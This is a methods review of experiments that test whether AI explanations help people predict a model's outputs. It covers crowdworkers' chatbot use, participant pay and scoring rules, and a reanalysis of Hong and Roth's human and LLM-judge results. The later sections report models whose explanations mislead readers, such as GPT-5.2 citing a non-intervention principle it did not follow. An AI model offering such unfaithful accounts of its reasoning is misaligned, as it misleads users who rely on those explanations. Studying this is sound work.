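### Does the recruitment platform matter?

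In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment with 800 people on Mechanical Turk and 711 on Prolific, a platform that specialises in research studies. Participants predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want to meet again, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's advice. The results did not differ significantly between platforms.

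This is encouraging, but the screen layout also differed between the two versions, which could have hidden a difference between the platforms. Participants were also predicting what couples wanted rather than what the AI would say.

Recruitment platforms now seem to differ greatly in how many participants use AI to answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people and found signs of language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Earlier results from Mechanical Turk may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of data collected there today.

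### How common are AI-generated answers?

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about collecting data online, and nine of the 155 respondents (5.8%) said they had used generative AI for some of their answers to it, though the instructions had not asked them to avoid it.

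*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that published estimates of AI use in online research range from 0% to 35%, and that most rely on self-reports or on detection tools that often give conflicting results. The study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the tasks they had submitted. AI-assisted submissions were rare, and a small number of people produced most of them. The histories would not show help from other chatbots, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

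Fully automated respondents, which complete a study without human involvement, are less common. The same study estimates that they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Xu and Malkin found none in their surveys, but AI agents are improving quickly, so these estimates may soon be out of date.

Most of this evidence comes from surveys, many of them with written answers. Participants in a simulation experiment usually only have to click, so they have less reason to ask a chatbot, but if they do, they leave no suspicious text behind.

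Chatbot answers can distort a simulation experiment in several ways, including by shrinking the measured benefit of explanations. A chatbot that gives the true answers will score the same whether or not the participant saw explanations. If 10% of people in each group rely on such a chatbot, a 10-point gain from explanations shrinks to 9 points, and the study needs about 23% more participants. If 80% do, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the study needs about 25 times as many.

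Chatbot use distorts the results more if it differs between groups. People who have to read long explanations may be more tempted to ask a chatbot for help than those who see only examples. If they paste in the explanations, the experiment partly measures how well a chatbot can use those explanations. And if the model they are predicting is a public chatbot, they can ask it the test question.

### What can screening still catch?

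Time limits and catch trials can still identify people who click at random. They are much less useful against AI use, because a capable chatbot can answer an easy question correctly and a participant can wait before submitting. A participant's good approval record is also weak protection, since *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that researchers routinely approved AI-assisted submissions.

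Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can show that someone pasted in a long answer instead of typing it. They also suggest adding instructions or questions aimed at AI systems. A simulation experiment could include one short written question for these checks, such as asking participants to describe a pattern they noticed. But a participant who uses a chatbot to write the answer may still have made their own predictions.

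Researchers can also disable copy and paste or ask participants not to use AI. Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve data quality. Someone who would have used a chatbot may give a careless answer instead.

Excluding anyone whose predictions always match the true answers would remove domain experts who expect the model to be right, along with participants who use a chatbot. If explanations teach people to expect mistakes, this rule would also remove more people from the control group than from the explanation group, which would bias the comparison between them.

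## How should participants be paid?

A good default is to pay participants a fixed fee plus a bonus for every prediction that matches the model's output, at the same rate in every group. This gives people who pass the screening for effort a reason to keep trying. Three of the five simulation experiments compared below paid no bonus. In a fourth, improving accuracy by 5 percentage points earned a participant about 15 cents in a 90-minute session. Larger bonuses make people work harder on some tasks, but it is unclear whether they change how much explanations help.

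### What should the bonus reward?

Suppose a participant is 80% sure that a film review is positive. The review contains the word "slow", and they have noticed that the model tends to label such reviews negative, so they are 70% sure that the model will output "negative". Their best answer is "positive" if the bonus is for the true label and "negative" if it is for matching the model. With a flat fee and vague instructions, they have to guess which answer the researchers want. If they answer "positive", the researchers will wrongly conclude that they don't understand the model.

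*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can't call people's decisions flawed unless the participants had enough information to work out the best answer. They need to know the rule for scoring answers, even if no money depends on it. Researchers should normally use the same rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers. Of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions the paper assessed, only 7 did this throughout, and 14 paid a flat fee.

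A flat fee does not invalidate a randomised comparison, but if both groups do badly, the researchers can't tell whether the task was too hard or the participants had no reason to try.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, the bonus for correct guesses directly rewarded simulation accuracy, which the researchers measured. The bonus for editing matched their measurements less closely, because participants earned 20 cents for flipping the model's output, but the researchers also analysed how far each edit lowered the model's confidence. Someone who cut that confidence from 97% to 60% without flipping the output earned no bonus for the edit.

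### What have simulation experiments paid?

| Experiment | Pay | Extra pay for 5 more points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | $15 an hour | Nothing |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (first experiment) | $2.50 | Nothing |
| Colin and colleagues | $1.40 for 5 to 8 minutes | Nothing |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | $3 plus an average bonus of $0.44 | Probably a few cents |
| *Explain, Edit, and Understand* | $20 for 90 minutes, plus 10 cents per correct guess and 20 cents per flipped output | 15 cents |

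The last figure comes from multiplying the number of guesses by the gain in accuracy and the bonus:

30 guesses × 0.05 × $0.10 = $0.15

The fixed fee of $20 works out at about 22 cents a minute, so 15 cents is the pay for about 40 seconds. Participants who received explanations had 20 of them to study. Someone who cared only about money, and valued their time at the fixed fee's rate, would not have spent more than about two seconds on each explanation to improve their predictions.

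Participants could earn more from the editing task. People who saw the list of key words flipped about five more outputs in training and two more in the test than the control group, which earned them about $1.40 more. The higher pay for editing may be one reason they learned which words to insert but not how to predict the model. The experiment can't show whether it was, because everyone earned the same rates.

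Researchers can do this kind of calculation before they recruit anyone. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the expected pay of two ideal participants, one who uses the information on the screen and one who ignores it. The paper applies this method to two award-winning experiments on charts. In one, about a fantasy sports team, using the charts raised expected pay from $1.66 to $2.17 (31%). In the other, about when to leave for a bus, the increase was 2% to 7%, depending on the scenario. In the least rewarding scenario, a participant who ignored every chart and always left at the same sensible time would have lost about 4 cents.

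Flat fees cause another problem when explanations take time to read. If a session lasts six minutes without explanations and eight with them, a fee of $1.40 pays the control group $14 an hour and the explanation group $10.50. The explanation group therefore has more reason to hurry or drop out. Paying it a higher fee could create a bias in the other direction, so it is safer to give the control group equal study time.

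Researchers rarely explain how they chose how much to pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI, a different task from predicting a model's output. Of these papers, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned bonuses and 47 mentioned both. Most researchers set the amounts by rule of thumb without giving a reason, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's advice. Only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. In one of those five, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, but paid it to everyone.

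### Proportional and threshold bonuses

Most of the bonuses Kaur and colleagues found depended on performance. A proportional bonus pays the same amount for every correct answer, such as 5 cents for each review. A threshold bonus pays a lump sum to anyone who reaches a set score, such as $5 for more than 65% correct. Some researchers instead pick one answer at random and pay $1 if it is right. This makes the prize look larger, but the average reward for being more accurate is the same as when the dollar is split equally among all the questions.

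Much of a proportional bonus rewards luck, because someone who guesses at random on questions with two options earns half of it on average. Wu and colleagues suggest reducing every payment by an amount that almost anyone would earn. In a simulation test with 30 such questions, researchers could pay only for correct answers beyond the 15 expected from guessing.

The table compares three schemes, each with a maximum bonus of $3. It shows how much 5 more points of accuracy would add to a participant's average bonus, assuming each answer has the same chance of being right.

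| Improvement in accuracy | 10 cents per correct answer | 20 cents per correct answer beyond 15 | $3 for at least 21 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 15 cents | 18 cents | 14 cents |
| 57% to 62% | 15 cents | 25 cents | 41 cents |
| 85% to 90% | 15 cents | 30 cents | 3 cents |

The threshold bonus is a strong incentive for people who might just reach 21, but a weak one for people who are almost certain to reach it. If the target were harder, the bonus would also be a weak incentive for people who have almost no chance of reaching it.

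The three schemes also differ in cost. Someone with 57% accuracy would earn an average of $1.71 from the first, about 49 cents from the second and about 31 cents from the third. For the same average cost as the first, researchers could pay 70 cents per correct answer beyond 15 in the second scheme. Improving from 57% to 62% would then raise average earnings by about 89 cents, six times as much as with the ordinary proportional bonus. Luck would still matter, since someone guessing at random would earn about 76 cents on average.

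Results from another task suggest that the exact threshold is not critical. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid crowdworkers 50 cents to look for 20 spelling mistakes in an article, and offered some of them another $1 for reaching a target. With a target of 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, people found 1.2 more mistakes than the group without a bonus (p = 0.049). With a target of 25%, they found 1.1 more (p = 0.082). A target of 100% brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

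### Paying for honest probabilities

Researchers can learn more from each answer if participants give a probability, such as a 70% chance that the model will output "positive". Hullman and colleagues recommend this, provided that the bonus is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can expect to earn more by reporting something other than their true belief. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. With a maximum of 10 cents per question, it pays:

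bonus = 10 cents × [1 − (r − x)²]

Here r is the participant's reported probability that the model outputs "positive", and x is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Suppose the participant believes the probability is 70%. If they report 70%, they earn 9.1 cents when the model outputs "positive" and 5.1 cents when it doesn't. Their expected bonus is 0.7 × 9.1 + 0.3 × 5.1 = 7.9 cents.

The table compares this with a rule that may look just as fair, in which the bonus falls in proportion to the gap between r and x.

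| Reported probability (true belief 70%) | Expected bonus, Brier score | Expected bonus, proportional to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 60% | 7.8 cents | 5.4 cents |
| 70% | 7.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 80% | 7.8 cents | 6.2 cents |
| 90% | 7.5 cents | 6.6 cents |
| 100% | 7.0 cents | 7.0 cents |

With the Brier score, the honest answer earns the most. With the other rule, the participant does best by claiming to be certain.

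However, the Brier score penalizes small errors very little. The expected loss is 10 cents × (report − belief)², so a report that is off by 10 percentage points costs the participant a tenth of a cent on average. Over 30 questions that adds up to 3 cents, which gives participants little reason to think carefully about whether 60% or 70% is closer to the truth.

The Brier score also gives people little reason to study. Someone who has learned nothing about the model can report 50% every time and be guaranteed 7.5 cents per question. If studying the explanations makes them 70% sure of each output, their expected bonus rises to 7.9 cents, a gain of 12 cents over 30 questions. With a simple bonus of 10 cents per correct guess, the same learning would raise their expected bonus from 5 cents to 7 cents per question, a gain of 60 cents.

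*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) finds the proper scoring rule that gives people the strongest incentive to become better informed when payments are capped. Expected pay under this rule is V-shaped, lowest for someone who knows only the starting odds and rising in a straight line as they become more confident in either direction. If the two outputs are equally common, this is the same as paying the full bonus for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The Brier score can give a much weaker incentive. It does better when the person setting the pay knows less about the participants, and *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) describes some such settings where it is the best choice.

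Paying by the Brier score can also lead risk-averse participants to misreport their beliefs. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who is 75% sure that a project will succeed and can earn up to 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, which a sufficiently risk-averse person will prefer. This should matter less in a simulation experiment with many small bonuses, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

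A fixed bonus per correct guess avoids the problem, since even a cautious person does best by naming the output they think more likely. Liu and Saona prove that, with two possible outcomes and under their model of risk aversion, this is essentially the only kind of payment that depends on the report and keeps people honest however much they dislike risk. It is also easy to explain. It is therefore usually better than the Brier score for a balanced test of whether explanations help. Asking for probabilities is worth the extra trouble when researchers want to know how confident people are, but the stakes then need to be higher.

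### Do bonuses change accuracy?

Bonuses improve accuracy if they are large enough and extra effort produces better answers. In the proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus did little, while each extra dollar of bonus led people to find 1.4 more mistakes on average (p = 0.002). Ho and colleagues also found that a $1 bonus made people better at spotting differences between pictures. But it did not clearly improve transcription of handwriting, where people were already about 95% accurate, or of heavily accented speech, where they were only about 75% accurate. People who spent longer on proofreading or spotting differences tended to do better, but time made no significant difference in the transcription tasks.

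A pilot study could show whether a bonus is likely to help in a simulation experiment. If participants who take longer don't predict better, it probably won't. For a bonus to help, the explanations also have to contain something that people don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* estimates this from a small group who do the task without explanations. In its reanalysis of a study on judging the sentiment of reviews, most of the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained. They changed accuracy by 2 points at most, and higher pay could hardly have made them much more useful.

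Even a flat fee can motivate crowdworkers, because the person who posted the task can reject poor work and refuse to pay. Ho and colleagues guaranteed some workers payment if they found at least one spelling mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it (p = 0.015). An unconditional extra $1 raised performance about as much as a $1 bonus tied to a target, but cost $1.50 per person rather than $0.97.

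Two experiments varied pay while people made decisions with help from AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked 114 people to solve mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was higher. People who could see the AI's proposed path also did so less often than people who saw only its answer. The researchers warn that studies with and without bonuses may reach different findings. However, they made separate hypotheses about pay and explanations, and none about whether explanations help more when the stakes are higher.

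Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how a bonus can encourage the wrong behaviour. They asked 180 people to identify distorted pictures, either by accepting an AI's answer or by solving the problem themselves. All three pay schemes had a maximum of £1.80:

| | Share of AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p per correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p per correct answer, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% |
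| 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Pay had a large effect on whether people accepted the AI's answers, but little or no effect on accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report both differences in accuracy from the first group as significant (p < 0.001), but the differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would give a p-value of about 0.6 with 60 people per group. Their analysis seems to have treated statistical weights as additional participants. The fall in reliance is not in doubt, because it was more than ten times as large in standard deviations.

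Some participants also gamed the second scheme by choosing to solve the problem alone and then entering the AI's answer. Several admitted that they had done this for the bonus. Participants in a simulation experiment would have a similar incentive if they were paid for opening explanations or spending time on them, because they could earn the money by clicking or waiting, whether or not they learned anything.

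None of the five simulation experiments in the pay table varied pay at random. Colin and colleagues found large gains with a flat fee, while the two experiments that paid bonuses found no significant gains in prediction. The models and explanations also differed, so these results can't be attributed to pay alone. A direct test would need four groups, one for each combination of explanations or no explanations and low or high bonuses. With 30 predictions per person, a starting accuracy of 60% and ρ = 0.05, the test would need about 960 people to detect a 5-point difference in the effect of explanations between low and high bonuses.

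Researchers running such a test would also have to prevent the better-paid version from attracting different people. Ho and colleagues solved this by paying workers 5 cents to join a list, assigning people from the list to pay levels at random, and only then inviting them to the task.

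## Do language models' own explanations help people predict them?

There is little evidence so far that language models' explanations of their answers help people predict the models. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, first without and then with its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose far more for language models that did the same task, but much of the gap comes from a difference in scoring.

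### Predicting answers to altered questions

The task was counterfactual simulation with yes/no questions. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. In the altered version, the Oscars had been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

In the second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Some explanations were chains of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and others were post-hoc justifications, written after the answer. In the bowling example, GPT-4 had reasoned that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. The altered question removes the first objection but not the second, so a reader still has to guess which one had more influence on GPT-4's answer.

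The volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. For each prediction, they rated their confidence and wrote a short justification.

Hong and Roth altered each of 50 questions in seven ways. Three language models wrote follow-up questions freely, and the other four kinds of change followed set recipes:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Change in points |
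|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| One or two relevant facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A key term replaced with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| A word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% | +2 |
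| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

### Is the two-point gain real?

The answer depends on how many predictions people made, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The caption of its results table gives 100 questions for each type of change, or 700 per phase. But 50 questions altered in seven ways make only 350, and the percentages fit that number better. With 50 answers per type, every percentage would be even, and 13 of the 14 are. The overall figures also match 215 and 222 correct answers out of 350. If 350 is the right total, people made seven more correct predictions with the explanations than without them.

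With 350 independent answers per phase, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 350] ≈ 3.7 points

The 95% interval then runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 9. With 700 answers, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the interval would run from about −3 to +7. Both intervals include zero but also gains large enough to be useful. Detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% power would take about 9,200 independent answers per phase.

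The same people seem to have answered the same questions in both phases, which could make the comparison more precise. Even so, a net gain of seven correct answers would be significant only if no more than nine answers had changed between right and wrong. The results for the separate types already imply about nine changes. With one more change in each direction, the gain would no longer be significant.

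Hong and Roth nevertheless write in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". The human results do not support this. They are more careful elsewhere, describing the human improvements as modest and uneven and acknowledging that the small sample limits the study's power to detect small effects.

They also point out that some items left little room for improvement. When the altered question was nearly the same as the original, many people were already right because they assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. But this ceiling effect can't explain the small overall gain, because average accuracy stayed at about 50% on the four hardest types of question, where people had far more room to improve. On the three easiest types, it rose from 78% to 82%.

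Another weakness is that no participants repeated the task without explanations, so the gain could be a practice effect. The instructions may also have confused people. The written guidelines described the explanation as covering the follow-up question, but the sample screen showed an explanation of the original answer, ending with "So the answer is no." Anyone who took the guidelines literally might have copied that answer to the follow-up question.

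Participants' comments show that some people found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the new question, while others were misled by a convincing detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

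### Confidence rose much more than accuracy

The rise in confidence is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hong and Roth do not report how much the ratings varied, but the rating scale limits how much they could have varied. Even if the ratings were as spread out as the two averages allow, and each person gave the same rating to every question within a phase, the rise of 1.17 points would still be about 2.5 standard errors.

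After reading the explanations, participants on average rated their confidence between "confident" and "very confident", yet 37% of their predictions were wrong. Someone who relies on a model only when they feel sure what it will do would therefore rely on it more often, but their judgement would improve little.

Some of this confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. But other research also suggests that explanations can be more convincing than useful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites an earlier study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, a language model's explanations made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

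### Other tests with people

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can follow a model's written reasoning. They recruited 80 people on Prolific and showed them two models' reasoning on simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants saw one sentence of the reasoning and four earlier ones. They had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write something different at that point.

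Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. People with more education or more experience of AI did no better.

This is good evidence that people can't easily tell which sentences influence later ones, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is useless for predicting answers. In the published example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model wrote a different next sentence but might still have reached the same answer. The experiment also had no group without the reasoning text, so it can't measure whether seeing the reasoning helps people predict answers.

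In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied longer outputs, which nobody could predict word for word. GPT-4 Turbo explained how it had summarised a news article or answered a medical question. Three annotators then checked whether the things it had described as important also appeared in its response to a similar input. These things appeared 81% to 89% of the time for news and 51% to 59% for medical advice.

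The study concludes that explanations help users predict news summaries better, but it had no condition without explanations. Most people would expect a summary to include the main event even without an explanation, so the high figure for news could reflect common sense. The annotators also saw the model's output while they checked it, so they did not have to predict anything.

### Why did language-model judges gain more?

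Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, which they called judges. On average, explanations from three models raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 31 points and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

These gains are not comparable with the human gain, because people had to answer yes or no every time, while the judges could decline to guess. The researchers counted a declined guess as a wrong answer, so a judge could raise its score just by guessing more often.

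The table shows how much this mattered for GPT-4's explanations, the kind that people saw. Its figures are averages of the published results over the seven question types and both kinds of explanation.

| | Weaker judge, without → with explanations | Stronger judge, without → with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 53% → 84% | 65% → 82% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84% → 86% | 84% → 87% |
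| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 44% → 74% | 55% → 72% |

The judges' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer barely changed. The explanations mainly made them willing to answer more questions. This is partly a real improvement, because they stayed accurate on questions they had previously declined. But the scoring exaggerates the improvement, since a judge forced to guess would have got some of those questions right even without an explanation.

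If the judges had flipped a coin whenever they declined, the weaker judge would have improved from about 68% to 82%, and the stronger one from about 72% to 81%. These gains of about 15 and 9 points are roughly half of what they were with refusals counted as wrong. The weaker judge would still have gained clearly more than people did. The stronger judge would have gained about 7 points more than people, but that difference is less than two standard errors of the human result and may be due to chance.

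The judges also seem to have made different mistakes from people. The weaker judge gave the same prediction as people on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them. If its mistakes were unrelated to people's, and it was as accurate on these questions as on the others it answered, the two would agree on about 58% and 60% of questions respectively. The stronger judge agreed with people less often, on 57% of questions in both phases. Whether a question is hard for a judge is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will be hard for people.

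### Larger experiments with machine predictors

Machine predictors cost little to run, so researchers can test them on thousands of questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, using five other models as predictors. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease. The predictors then predicted its judgement of another patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol.

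They measured the gain as a share of the errors that the predictors made without explanations:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Depending on the model being explained, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points and cut the predictors' errors by 11% to 36.5%. The volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment cut their errors by about 5% (2.0 / 38.6), although the tasks were different.

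Most of the benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the best models in each family, the replacements removed 28% to 33% of errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was consistent, so the models' own explanations contained some extra information, but another model's explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain.

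Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

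All the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, so the results do not show that explanations would help people predict a model, although an online summary by the researchers says their measure tests whether explanations help "people" do this.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a follow-up by Hong and Roth, also used a model, GPT-5 mini, to predict how three small models would answer questions about a text passage. Chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, and post-hoc explanations by only 3 to 4. The two kinds had helped the judges about equally in the earlier experiment, so the advantage of chains of thought does not seem to carry over between tasks.

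Much of the gain from chains of thought seems to have come from information about the passage rather than the model. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. Given a chain of thought that included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5 mini could have found this fact in the passage without any explanation. One model's reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini predict other models. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama 3, and by about 18 when it was predicting the other two models.

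### Can machine predictors stand in for people?

A machine predictor can also gain too little from an explanation, because it may be able to do the task without reading it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with models that classify text, for example by guessing a person's profession from a short biography. Four language models predicted the classifiers' outputs with and without three kinds of explanation. Three of the four improved only slightly with explanations.

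The researchers had balanced the test items by correctness, yet on several datasets predictors scored over 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. To reach 70%, a predictor has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct output:

(100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%

The predictors apparently tended to make the same mistakes as the classifiers, so balancing by correctness protects less well against this shortcut when the participants are machines. Explicitly telling the predictors to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

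Replacing a class name such as "surgeon" with "Class 0" stops predictors from relying on the name, but creates a different problem, because an explanation can reveal the hidden name. The researchers tested this label leakage with an explanation that only named the class, and it beat every genuine concept-based method they compared it with.

These results come from fairly small predictors and explanations of classifiers, not chatbots' explanations of themselves. A more capable predictor might use explanations better or depend on them even less. The paper also notes that small gains do not prove the predictors failed to use the explanations, which may have contained little new information.

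Testing machines on more questions can't correct for these differences from people. If the gain for machines differs from the gain for people, the typical error in using one to estimate the other is:

(total error)² = (difference between the true gains)² + (random error)²

Suppose explanations improve a machine's predictions by 9 points and people's by 2. Using the machine's result to estimate the benefit to people then gives an answer that is 7 points too high on average. With 350 answers per condition and a random error of 3.7 points, the total error is about 7.9 points. With 35,000 answers, the random error falls to about 0.4 points, but the total error is still 7.0 because collecting more answers from the machine doesn't reduce the difference between the machine and people.

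Running one model many times is also not equivalent to testing many people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compared how people and language models play strategic games, agents running the same model with the same instructions hardly differed from one another, while people differed considerably. A thousand runs are therefore more like one person answering a thousand times. Using several models adds some variety, but they may not differ in the ways people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that different models can give substantially different responses, and argues that they cannot replace human participants in situations too far from their training data. A new type of explanation could be one of those situations.

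Machines may substitute better for people in simpler parts of an experiment. In the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo could do the annotators' job of checking whether a text contained particular details. On news summaries, it agreed with the three annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Its agreement on medical advice was somewhat lower. But checking a text for details is much easier to standardise than predicting what a model will do.

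To find out whether machines can replace people in a prediction task, researchers need to give both the same questions and the same rule about guessing, then compare their gains. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also recommends using several predictors, including many questions that the model got wrong, and choosing tasks that the predictors can't easily solve from prior knowledge. Showing that the two gains are within 5 points of each other would take roughly as many people as measuring the human gain directly. Machine predictors would therefore save money only if the match also held for later explanations and models, and researchers would still have to recheck it with people from time to time.
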